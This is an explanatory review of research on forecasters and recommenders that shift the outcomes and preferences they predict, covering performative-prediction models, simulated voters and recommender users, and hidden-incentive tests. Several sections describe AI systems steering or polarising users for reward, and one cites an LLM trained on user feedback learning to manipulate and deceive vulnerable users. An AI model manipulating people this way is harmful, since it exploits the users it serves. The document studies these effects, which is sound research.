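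Tsoy and colleagues measure a learner's impact in two ways. Bias is the expected gap between the prediction and the mean of the outcomes that test it. Mean shift is the gap between the population's mean and what that mean would have been in the same round if α had been 0.

### Why the accurate prediction is not the best one

Because z² is always ¼, the expected loss of a prediction θ on outcomes with mean p is

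θ² − 2θp + ¼ = (θ − p)² + (¼ − p²)

The term (θ − p)² is the error, which is zero when the prediction θ equals the mean p. The term ¼ − p² is the variance of the outcome, which is ¼ when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If predictions don't influence p, a learner can only reduce the error, so it predicts p. If they do, it can also reduce the variance by moving p away from 0.

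With a small push, a learner can almost always reduce the uncertainty by more than it increases the error. Suppose the mean and the natural mean are both 0.2, α is 0.2, and the learner predicts 0.21. The mean rises to 0.202, so the prediction is off by 0.008 and the error is 0.000064. But the uncertainty falls by 0.0008, more than twelve times as much. This happens because the error grows with the square of the inaccuracy, while the uncertainty falls roughly in proportion to it. The learner has no motive to push only if α or the mean is 0.

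A certain yes and a certain no have the same low loss, so the learner steers towards whichever is cheaper to reach.

### When outcomes follow the prediction

In slow deployment, people adapt to a prediction before its test. Once the population has settled, the formulas of Tsoy and colleagues for the best prediction reduce to a simple rule:

θ − p = αθ/(1 − κb), with b = (1 − |α|)λ

Here κ is the discount factor and b is the share of any change in the mean that survives into the next round. A slightly higher prediction raises the next mean by α per unit, the one after by αb, the one after that by αb², and so on. The rule takes the discounted sum of these effects. A next-round optimiser has κ = 0 and a bias of αθ. As κ approaches 1, the planner approaches the steady-state optimiser. Naive retraining repeats the last mean it observed, so it has no bias in a settled population.

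The table gives the long-run results for a natural mean of 0.2, inertia of 0.5 and feedback of 0.2. The planner's discount factor is 0.9.

| Learner | Prediction | Population mean | Bias | Mean shift | Error | Uncertainty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retraining | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Next-round optimiser | 0.286 | 0.229 | 0.057 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
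| Planner | 0.376 | 0.259 | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.014 | 0.183 | 0.197 |
| Steady-state optimiser | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.018 | 0.179 | 0.197 |

The retrained model forecasts a probability of 70%, which is correct. The next-round optimiser forecasts 79%, which produces an actual probability of 73%, and the planner forecasts 88%, which produces 76%. The next-round optimiser achieves two-thirds of the planner's reduction in loss. Extending the horizon from the next round to the steady state lowers the loss by only another 0.004, but it doubles both the forecast's bias and the shift in the population.

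The bias of a learner that doesn't look past the next round is also limited. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the same linear response without inertia. Its bound implies that the best forecast of a yes-or-no event, under squared error, misses the true probability by at most α/2. The bound still holds for a next-round optimiser when there is inertia, because the optimiser's bias is αθ and θ cannot exceed ½. When α is 0.2, the limit is 10 percentage points. The planner is off by almost 12, so a well-informed learner with that much bias must be taking later rounds into account.

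Naive retraining looks harmless in this table partly because the population has settled. If the natural mean is 0 but the population is still at 0.2, retraining predicts 0.2, the mean falls to 0.12, and the bias is 0.08. A next-round optimiser accounts for this fall and predicts 0.133, with a bias of 0.027. Bias can therefore come from lagging behind a moving population as well as from steering it.

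Retraining causes no shift here partly because of how the response equation is written. The weights on the prediction and on the natural tendency add up to 1 when α is positive, so predicting the natural mean leaves it unchanged. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2025) studies a regression with many features in which the prediction's effect is added to the natural relationship. If the feedback on a feature is 0.2, retraining without a penalty settles on a coefficient 25% larger than the natural one. If the feedback is −0.2, the coefficient ends up about 17% smaller.

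### When outcomes move away from the prediction

When α is −0.2 and everything else is unchanged, the population mean ends at 0.100 under naive retraining, 0.104 under the next-round optimiser and 0.106 under the planner. Naive retraining therefore moves the population furthest from its natural mean of 0.2. Tsoy and colleagues prove that, in the long run, retraining shifts the population more than the planner does for every negative α, as long as the planner's predictions don't reach the extremes.

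The ranking reverses because steering now counteracts the forecast's influence. An accurate forecast of a likely yes makes yes less likely, which moves the mean from 0.2 towards 0. This increases the uncertainty, so a learner that anticipates its influence has an incentive to limit this shift. It understates the chance of a yes, people react less strongly, and the mean stays a little closer to 0.2. Retraining doesn't take this effect into account, so people react in full.

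The planner's resistance under negative feedback is weak, because it adds more prediction error and reduces uncertainty less than steering does under positive feedback. With positive feedback, the mean follows the prediction, so changing the prediction by 0.01 opens a gap of only 0.008 between them in the next round. With negative feedback, the mean moves the other way and the gap is 0.012. The mean is also closer to 0, where the uncertainty curve is flatter. The planner's long-run loss is 0.2393, compared with 0.2400 for retraining.

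### Shift from what?

Whether 0.100 is a large shift depends on what the population is compared with. Tsoy and colleagues compare it with people who do not react to predictions at all. A forecaster can produce that population by staying silent only if silence has the same effect as setting α to 0, which is an assumption about people. When feedback is negative, an accurate forecaster in this model cannot produce it, because keeping the mean at 0.2 would require a prediction of −0.2, a 30% forecast for an event with a 70% chance.

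Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a different baseline for changes in users' preferences. They ask how preferences would evolve under a recommender that chose items at random. The counterpart here is a forecaster who announces random numbers that average 0. The population mean would then average 0.133 in the long run, for either sign of α. A further option is to compare each learner with naive retraining. With α at −0.2, the results are:

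| Learner | Population mean | Shift from no reaction (0.200) | Shift from random forecasts (0.133) | Shift from naive retraining (0.100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retraining | 0.100 | −0.100 | −0.033 | 0 |
| Next-round optimiser | 0.104 | −0.096 | −0.029 | +0.004 |
| Planner | 0.106 | −0.094 | −0.027 | +0.006 |

Retraining moves the population most when measured against either of the first two baselines, and the planner moves it most when measured against the last, which is retraining itself. The comparison with retraining is the best measure of steering, because retraining influences the data without selecting for that influence. By this measure, the planner steers more than the next-round optimiser under both positive and negative feedback, but its effect is about ten times larger under positive feedback (0.059 versus 0.006). The other baselines measure the forecaster's effect on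 people more broadly.

Measuring against a baseline can also attribute changes to the learner that would have happened anyway. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem for agents penalized for changing their surroundings. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop other people from changing things too. In one of the paper's test environments, the agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. In the forecasting model, a population that starts at 0 would drift to 0.2 by itself, and using the starting state as the baseline would attribute the whole drift to the learner.

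Another of their baselines compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in the latest step only. Under positive feedback, this comparison counts 0.029 of the planner's shift of 0.059, because the rest is left over from earlier rounds. With an inertia of 0.9, it would capture only a tenth of any long-run shift. To include delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues also compare how the two situations would continue.

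### Rapid deployment isolates the horizon

In slow deployment, even a learner that ignores later rounds makes biased predictions, so it is hard to tell a long horizon from a short one. In rapid deployment, the mean p_t of the outcomes that test θ_t is already fixed, so bias can benefit the learner only in later rounds.

Take the same values as in the first table, with α at 0.2 and the population at its natural mean. With only one round, the best prediction is 0.200. With two, the learner predicts p₁ accurately in the second round, so it only has to balance the error of its first prediction against the uncertainty in the second round. Leaving out constants, it minimises

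(θ₀ − p₀)² − κp₁²

Raising θ₀ by a small amount raises p₁ by α times as much, so the best bias is καp₁. When κ is 0.9, the prediction rises to 0.237.

| | Accurate first prediction | Best first prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 0.200 | 0.237 |
| Loss in the first round | 0.2100 | 0.2114 |
| Mean in the second round | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| Loss in the second round | 0.2100 | 0.2070 |

The learner accepts an extra loss of 0.0014 now to reduce its later loss by 0.0030 (0.0027 after discounting), which is a minimal form of planning. When α is −0.2, the learner instead lowers its first prediction to 0.178 so that the second mean is 0.124 rather than 0.120.

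Planning over more rounds strengthens the incentive to steer the population. With an unlimited horizon and positive feedback, the learner's prediction starts at 0.289 and eventually settles at 0.346, with a population mean of 0.249. Naive retraining and the next-round optimiser both stay at 0.200.

### Jumping to certainty

When people follow predictions closely enough, the best prediction stops being a compromise and becomes an extreme. For a single round of slow deployment, let s be the mean that would follow if nobody reacted. Substituting the response into the loss gives

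(1 − 2α)θ² − 2(1 − |α|)sθ + ¼

If α is below ½, this is a parabola with a lowest point. If α is ½ or more, the parabola no longer opens upwards and the minimum is at one end of the range, so the learner announces 0% or 100%, depending on the sign of s. With α at ½, a population with a 51% natural chance of a yes gets a forecast of 100% and ends up at 75.5%, while one with a 49% chance gets a forecast of 0% and ends up at 24.5%.

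Predictions can reach their 100% limit well before that. With a natural mean of 0.2 and inertia of 0.5, the next-round optimiser's long-run forecast reaches 100% when α is about 0.31, and the planner's does so at about 0.24. The retrained model's long-run forecast stays at 70% for every positive α.

Because of the jump, a slight mistake about where a population started could lead a learner near the dividing line to send that population to either extreme.

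### Learning the response first

All these results assume that the learner knows α, λ, π and the starting mean. Tsoy and colleagues also tested learners that had to estimate some of them.

In one test, with slow deployment and a single round, the learner knows how people respond but has to estimate the current mean from a sample. When α is 0.2, the optimal formula multiplies that estimate by 1.33, which also magnifies the sampling error. If the true mean is 0.2, the formulas imply that steering with this formula beats predicting the sample mean only when the sample has about 36 or more observations.

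In two further simulations, the learner had to discover the response from data. Both used a natural mean of 0.2, α = 0.15 and 100 observations per round. One learner faced a series of separate one-round problems without inertia. In each round, it chose the prediction that looked best under the most favourable parameter values that were plausible given the data so far. The other learner faced a single continuing population. It announced 0% or 100% at random for four rounds, fitted the parameters to the results, and then followed the optimal plan for its estimates. In both simulations, the predictions and population means soon converged to the theoretical values for a fully informed learner.

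A learner can find the steering policy without being told how people respond. But both learners knew in advance that the response was linear, which is the main reason the problem is easy. The exploration was also extreme. If a population at its natural mean hears a forecast of 0%, the expected loss in that round is about 0.6, nearly three times that of an accurate forecast, and the population moves further than it would under either learner's eventual policy.

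### A drug and two roads

Tsoy and colleagues apply positive feedback to a company that estimates how well its drug works. A more optimistic estimate leads to more cures because of the placebo effect. With the numbers in the first table, a drug that would naturally cure 70% of patients cures 76% under the planner. This benefits patients, but the planner predicts 88%. Such overestimates can make it harder to find the best drug, and the limit on predictions makes this worse. With the same feedback, the planner would eventually predict 100% for every drug with a natural cure rate above about 77%, so nobody could use the forecasts to tell these drugs apart.

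The benefit to patients is also accidental, and it occurs only when the drug would naturally cure more than 50% of them. If the drug would naturally cure 30%, the planner claims that it cures 12%, and 24% recover. Six more patients in every hundred stay ill because outcomes are easier to predict when fewer people recover.

Kirev and colleagues apply the placebo case to individual patients. A pessimistic forecast, that the disease will progress, raises a patient's natural risk q to (1 − a)q + a, while an optimistic forecast leaves it unchanged. Suppose a is 0.2 and a patient's natural risk is 47%. An optimistic forecast is wrong 47% of the time, while a pessimistic one raises the risk to 57.6% and so is wrong only 42.4% of the time. A classifier that minimises performative risk therefore gives this patient the pessimistic forecast, and does the same for everyone whose natural risk is between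 about 44% and 50%.

The other case in Tsoy and colleagues' paper is a service that predicts which of two roads will be less busy. Drivers switch to the recommended road, so the feedback is negative. If road A would naturally be the quieter one on 70% of days, with α at −0.2 and slow deployment that share falls to 60.0% under retraining and 60.6% under the planner. Every forecaster evens out use of the roads. Retraining shifts it the most, which may well be the most desirable result. The planner's bias does some harm because it sends some drivers to the worse road.

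Fast updates and strong reactions change this. With λ at 0.5 and κ at 0.9, no steady forecast is optimal under rapid deployment once α is below about −0.62. The planner then alternates between extreme forecasts, like the congestion forecaster who announced 0% and 100% on successive days. With α at −0.9, road A then has a 94% chance of being the quieter road one day and an 8% chance the next.

### What one number leaves out

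The calculations are exact, but none of the parameter values comes from a real population. Tsoy and colleagues defend the straight-line response as an approximation to any weak, smooth response. This argument supports the results for small α but does little to justify the jumps and oscillations, which occur when the response is strong and the predictions are as far apart as possible.

A constant α also means that people never learn from the forecaster's past errors. A company that claimed an 88% cure rate year after year, while 76% of patients recovered, would probably lose some of its audience's trust. Its influence would then shrink, and a planner that foresaw this would have a reason to exaggerate less. Because the model leaves out reputation, a patient forecaster may steer less in reality than it does in the model.

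With a binary outcome, a learner has a reason to steer because moving the mean away from 0 always reduces the variance. In the earlier example with normal outcomes, the mean and variance could change separately, so steering gained nothing when the variance was fixed. The regression that Cyffers and colleagues study also has fixed noise. With unlimited data, retraining there already reaches the lowest possible performative risk, even though it distorts the coefficients. They score their models on the distribution that no model has influenced, partly to avoid rewarding a model for making people easier to predict. By that standard, naive retraining would beat the next-round optimiser and the planner in both of the long-run comparisons above, because its prediction is always closest to the natural mean.

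With only two outcomes, a forecast can push people along only one line, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that this makes the problem unusually easy to correct. A proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. For two outcomes and a known limit on the strength of the response, they construct proper scoring rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as accurate as one likes, although the penalty for a given error must then vary enormously across the range of probabilities. They prove that no proper scoring rule can do this for three outcomes. They also simulated squared-error forecasts of five outcomes under randomly generated linear responses. Across the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

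## What do simulated voters and recommender users show?

Tsoy and colleagues describe a population by one number, but people have opinions on many issues, and two people can react to the same message in opposite ways. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) simulates voters who behave like this. A political party takes a position, which attracts some voters and repels others.

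### Two terms in one update

In their general setting, each person has a position p that changes every round in response to the learner's decision u. If the learner never changed its decision, the person would settle at a position h(u), which also depends on that person's fixed traits. The learner wants the decision with the lowest average loss ℓ(u, p) once everyone has settled. Each round, it samples some people and updates its decision:

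u_{k+1} = u_k − η · average of [∇_u ℓ(u_k, p) + ∇h(u_k) · ∇_p ℓ(u_k, p)]

Here η is the step size. As in performative gradient descent, the first term adapts the decision to the current sample and the second shapes future samples. The second term is the sensitivity ∇h (how far a person's settled position moves per unit change in the decision) times the effect of that move on the loss.

The learner needs no other information about how people respond. If the response is linear, the sensitivity is the same for everyone, and the learner could find it by changing the decision and waiting for people's responses to settle. Stateful PerfGD instead computes this long-run effect from two estimated slopes. The sensitivity is harder to learn when the response isn't linear, because it then varies with the person and the decision.

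Because the sampled people are still adapting, the learner's gradient is slightly wrong. He et al. prove that small steps limit this error. Over T rounds, the average squared gradient shrinks as 1/√T, the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent when the data don't depend on the learner's decisions. The proof assumes that people converge steadily to their settled positions under any fixed decision.

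### A party among polarising voters

In the voting simulation, a voter's opinions on 20 issues form an arrow p of length 1. The party's position q is an arrow of length at most 1. The voter's affinity for the party is the inner product p·q. For a party position of full length, this is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. After each round, the voter's new opinion points in the direction of

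λp + (1 − λ)p₀ + σ(p·q)q

where p₀ is the voter's original opinion. The last term makes voters polarise around the party. It pulls voters with positive affinity towards the party and pushes voters with negative affinity away.

The formula implies that small initial differences can grow very large. The table shows where two voters settle if they start 10° apart, one less than 90° from a fixed party position of full length and the other more than 90° from it.

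| Starting angle from the party | Settled angle, λ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5 | Settled angle, λ = 0.9 and σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 85° | 68.5° | 28.3° |
| 95° | 111.5° | 151.7° |

The party wants the highest average affinity after opinions have settled. He et al. compared three ways of searching for the best position, using 1,000 simulated voters and polling 50 at a time. Plain retraining takes a step towards the average opinion in each poll. Delayed retraining takes the same kind of step every fifth round, so that opinions have time to adapt in between. The anticipating method updates every round and adds the second term. As a benchmark, they used a standard optimiser with full access to the voters' data and the opinion formula.

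With λ at 0.4 and σ at 0.5, most voters started between 80° and 100° from the party, so average affinity was close to zero. Under all three methods, most ended between 40° and 80° away, or at affinities of 0.17 to 0.77 for a party position of full length. The anticipating method came closest to the benchmark in both affinity and chosen position. Both forms of retraining left more voters between 100° and 110°, where their negative affinity lowers the average.

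In the second setting, with λ at 0.9 and σ at 0.2, voters were less attached to their original opinions. Most ended 15° to 25° from the party, with affinities above 0.9. Anticipation still helped, but less, because affinity had little room to rise. Under delayed retraining, the distribution of final angles had two peaks, which He and colleagues describe as polarisation.

The retrained party also ended much closer to most voters, although it never considered its effect on them. These angles don't measure how far the voters moved, because the party moved too. Some of the anticipating method's advantage also comes from information a real party would lack. Its sensitivity formula uses the true values of λ and σ and each sampled voter's original opinion. The researchers list learning the sensitivity from data and measuring the effect of errors in it as future work.

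### Prices that chase demand

Their other simulation has a recommender that sets prices for 100 items. Each price must be between 0 and 5, and the prices must add up to 250. A single user chooses among the items based on habit, price and original tastes. Once choices settle, prices determine 62.5% of them and original tastes the rest. The recommender's objective is a high average price paid, with a small bonus for variety in the user's choices.

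A version with two items shows how retraining goes wrong. Suppose the prices must add up to 5, the user's original tastes favour one item by 70% to 30%, and there is no bonus for variety. Retraining treats the user's choices as fixed, so it keeps raising the price of whichever item sells more. It stops at prices of 2.99 and 2.01, where the user buys both equally often and pays 2.50 on average, the same as if the prices were equal. Stopping earlier, at 2.74 and 2.26, would earn 2.518 on average, because the favourite would still sell more often despite its higher price.

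In the full simulation, plain and delayed retraining both settled well short of the benchmark. A method that used only observed payoffs converged slowly. The anticipating method came much closer. It was also the only method under which the user's choices ended up close to those the benchmark prices would produce.

In both simulations the learner is a steady-state optimiser, meaning that it optimises the result after its environment has settled. The justification from He and colleagues is partly that the average result approaches the settled one over a long enough period. But their learner has no reason to take an unpopular position for a while to prepare voters for another, so its success is not evidence about whether such learners become planners.

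### Matching opinions or planning ahead

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) describes two recommenders, one of which forecasts several rounds ahead. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and the recommender shows everyone the same item, which expresses an opinion on the same scale. A user's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, other users' current opinions and the item's opinion. Users prefer items that agree with them, so the recommender's loss is the sum of the squared differences between the item's opinion and each user's.

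The first recommender always shows the average of current opinions, as naive retraining would. The second has an exact model of how opinions evolve, which it uses to calculate the best settled state and then plan a sequence of items that leads there.

In a simple example, two users don't influence each other. A's original opinion is 1, and A gives it 80% of the weight. B's original opinion is 0, and B gives it only 20%. Both give the remaining weight to the recommended item.

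| Recommender | Item shown in the long run | A settles at | B settles at | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches current opinions | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.051 |
| Plans ahead | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.038 |

The planner favors the stubborn user's opinion because B will follow. But a recommender that only matches opinions already moves B by 0.64, and planning adds just 0.11. No recommender could hold B above 0.8, since B never gives up the remaining 20%. Sprenger and colleagues derive limits of this kind for whole networks and suggest using them to judge how open a network is to manipulation. They found that matching performed well compared with planning, but they also present a case where the optimal recommender shifts opinions drastically.

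How a study scores engagement affects whether a recommender gains by making opinions more extreme. In this model, an opinion and a recommendation that match at 0.5 score the same as a pair that match at 1. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) instead multiplies opinion by recommendation, so a match at 10 scores a hundred times as much as a match at 1. Its recommender has an infinite horizon and is penalised for polarised opinions, for exposing users to strong recommendations, and for drift from the opinions that would have formed without it.

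They prove that the recommender keeps opinions stable if the penalties on polarisation and drift together exceed

(engagement weight)² / (4 × exposure weight)

using the largest engagement weight and the smallest penalties if these vary across users and topics. With an engagement weight of 2 and an exposure weight of 1, the two penalties must add up to more than 1. If the engagement weight doubles, they must add up to more than 4. When engagement counts for too much, opinions can grow without limit, or no best policy may exist. This runaway is possible only because opinions in the model have no upper bound, which Sprenger and colleagues impose.

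### Short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders

Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders that differed only in how much they valued future rewards. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. The short-sighted recommender had a discount factor of 0 per step and the long-horizon one had 0.99. A recommendation changes the user's preferences only after the user has chosen from it, so the short-sighted recommender gains nothing from the change.

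Each simulated user's preference and each item's content are represented as directions on a circle. Engagement is 1 when the two directions match and −1 when they are opposite. Users choose partly at random, favouring items they like. They then expect future recommendations to resemble the content they have just seen most often, and they tend to adopt preferences that such content would satisfy.

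All users start near 130°. The simulation makes their choices less random around 80° and especially around 270°. A recommender can get more reward from users whose choices are less random, so it can get the most from users at 270°. With random recommendations, users drift mostly towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender drives them to 270° instead, although that is much further from where they start. The short-sighted recommender pushes them the same way, but much less strongly.

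The researchers then asked how engaging the chosen items would have been for the same users with their initial preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Each figure below is a total over a user's whole history, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Actual engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
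|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the items users ended up choosing would have been worth nothing to them under their initial preferences. Since the two recommenders had the same training method and users, the difference between them reflects the incentive to steer. The short-sighted recommender's low scores in the last two columns show how much preferences can move without that incentive.

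The penalty adds the two comparison scores to the reward, with the same weight as engagement. The recommender then earns the most reward by recommending items that users like now and would also have liked otherwise. Under the long horizon, the penalty brought preferences much closer to both baselines. It also cut engagement by 30%, to slightly below what the short-sighted recommender achieved without a penalty.

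The long-horizon recommender scored higher on the combined measure than the short-sighted one when both had the penalty (16.05 against 12.90). Foresight therefore helped limit the shift once the reward included a penalty for it. This doesn't show that users were better off, because the recommender was trained to maximise that same measure. Carroll and colleagues also warn that a system that tried to hold preferences at their starting point would be undesirable, since people change their minds for good reasons.

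A real firm can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 10,000 simulated histories of recommendations and choices. They assumed that the firm knows how preferences translate into choices, but not how preferences change. The penalty still worked when they trained long-horizon recommenders on this learned model. The true combined score was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model predicted 15.15 and 7.17, so an auditor using it would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly underestimated the harm from steering by the one without the penalty.

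### Losing clicks to gain more later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a simulation in which steering clearly lowers the immediate reward. A recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns 1 point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999. There are five types of user. The "strong left" user, for instance, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others.

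The simulation has one rule for how preferences change. Whenever left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Centrists' preferences don't change. The rule is based on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan.

The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. Its only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, and then it switched to mostly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often.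 It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they liked. The same pattern appeared with four types of user that were not in its training.

This is planning, because the recommender gives up clicks now for more clicks later. By the researchers' own test, it also exploits users, because the same training would have produced a different policy if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Without that effect, showing a left-wing user a run of right-wing articles would only lose clicks.

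Showing a user opposing articles sacrifices clicks now, and whether it gains more clicks later depends on how strongly each article polarises the user. The table shows the calculation for a strong-left user whose leanings the recommender has already identified, assuming that each right-wing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by a fixed factor.

| Factor per opposing article | Best number of opposing articles | Expected clicks in 30 recommendations |
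|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0 | 12.00 |
| 1.03 | 4 | 12.11 |
| 1.05 | 12 | 14.13 |
| 1.10 | 7 | 17.95 |

A recommender that showed only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. The planner would do this for a user with a factor of 1.02. For a user with a factor of 1.10, the same planner would first show seven right-wing articles and get almost 50% more clicks in total.

Even in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the manipulative recommender earned only slightly more reward than one that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. They find this concerning because repeated training kept producing the manipulative policy when a largely harmless one would have done nearly as well. It also means that a firm could avoid this kind of steering while giving up little reward, at least with users like these.

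### Where the users' reactions come from

These experiments are good evidence that a system that values later rewards can find ways to change people that increase those rewards, even if it sees only clicks and nobody has told it that preferences can change. They are poor evidence about how real people would react, because the researchers wrote the users' reactions themselves. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) makes the general point that modelling choices strongly shape the results of recommender simulations.

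Much of the effect can disappear if users are able to opt out, which neither the voters nor the recommender users in the earlier simulations could do. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that content influences them and consume less of it, either on a fixed schedule or in response to how their opinions are changing. It shows mathematically that such users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions and still benefit from the platform.

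Researchers have begun to simulate users with language models instead of handwritten rules. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a memory of past choices and periodically reflects on them to update a profile of its preferences, so its preferences can change without an explicit formula. But each user also has a permanent base profile, drawn from a real person's history, that anchors its preferences. The simulation's design therefore still partly determines how far those preferences can drift.

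It is also unclear whether language models change their preferences as people do. In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing simulated users produce realistic short-term responses but miss fatigue, mood and shifting preferences. Their simulator adds three internal states that change over time, and they fit its behaviour to real interaction logs. Like other existing records, these logs are a weaker guide to how people would respond if a recommender steered them into situations the logs don't cover.

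*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) goes further by comparing its simulated users with the results of real A/B tests of food recommendations, which checks how people respond to a given recommender. The paper says its simulated users may need preferences that can change lastingly before they are used in longer-running settings, especially for training recommenders that influence people over time. A simulator that passes a test of short-term realism may therefore still be unsuitable for measuring steering.

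An average over all users can also hide the people who are easiest to steer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. The results suggest that the model can learn to target those users with manipulation even if they are only a tiny fraction of the total. The paper describes its simulated feedback as realistic only for certain minorities of users. It also notes that current training methods of this kind maximise only short-term outcomes, so a system may not need a long horizon to learn to exploit people.

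## Can a learner built to be short-sighted steer anyway?

A designer worried about long-horizon steering can train a learner with a discount factor of 0, so that it gains nothing from later rounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this precaution in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In these early experiments on tiny systems, some learners with short-sighted objectives still gave up present performance for later gains, depending on the training method.

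### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an algorithm's influence on its own data "auto-induced distributional shift." An incentive for such a shift is present if the shift would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to cause the shift more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually causes the shift more often than chance.

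A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away users whose clicks are harder to predict. A short-sighted recommender gets no information about how its choices change the user base, so the incentive exists but is hidden from it. A different training method might reveal the incentive, but even then the recommender might not pursue it, because working out which articles drive those users away could be too hard. Engineers already hide another incentive routinely when they keep test data away from a model, which could otherwise raise its test score by memorising them.

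Hiding a learner's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't prevent it from changing them by accident, as can happen with naive retraining. Krueger and colleagues still think hiding the incentive is often better than giving the learner an incentive to keep preferences fixed.

When a learner in a complicated system doesn't act on an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden from it or it was too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it.

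### Two small tests

In the first test, a learner with no inputs predicts two numbers each round. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for the current round is 0 for each. Whenever the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number has no noise in the next round. If each number normally has a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the current round's loss and removes 1 from the next round's loss. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this trade.

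The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here an agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe. Its rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −½, so a planner with a discount factor above ½ would cooperate. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should defect, so defecting counts as a pass in this test.

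The learner passed both tests under plain training. It used ordinary gradient descent in the first test and REINFORCE with the discount factor set to 0 in the second. REINFORCE adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows it.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners while each trains as before. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T rounds, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner's score was its reward, or its loss with the sign reversed, in the last of those T rounds.

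With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed both tests, although nobody had changed the loss or the rewards. A larger population is more likely to contain an outlier that gives up present reward and gains from it later, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy that outlier. No learner in these tests forecasts anything. The agent in the dilemma is a single number that sets its probability of defecting, so any preference for future reward must come from the outer loop's selection.

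### Longer spans and correlated habits

An outer loop can favour later gains because its score covers more than one round. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximised the total reward over the last T rounds. The agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

However, population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was one round and the score included no later reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's present policy and its past action. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it scores 0. A habitual defector scores −½, so the outer loop favors agents that habitually cooperate.

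They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns ½, so the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy also earns ½ because its defection follows cooperation, but the original defector earns −½ and comes last. Defection beats cooperation only in the first round after the switch. By the third round, both defectors earn −½ while the other three agents still earn 0, and the outer loop begins to replace defectors with cooperators.

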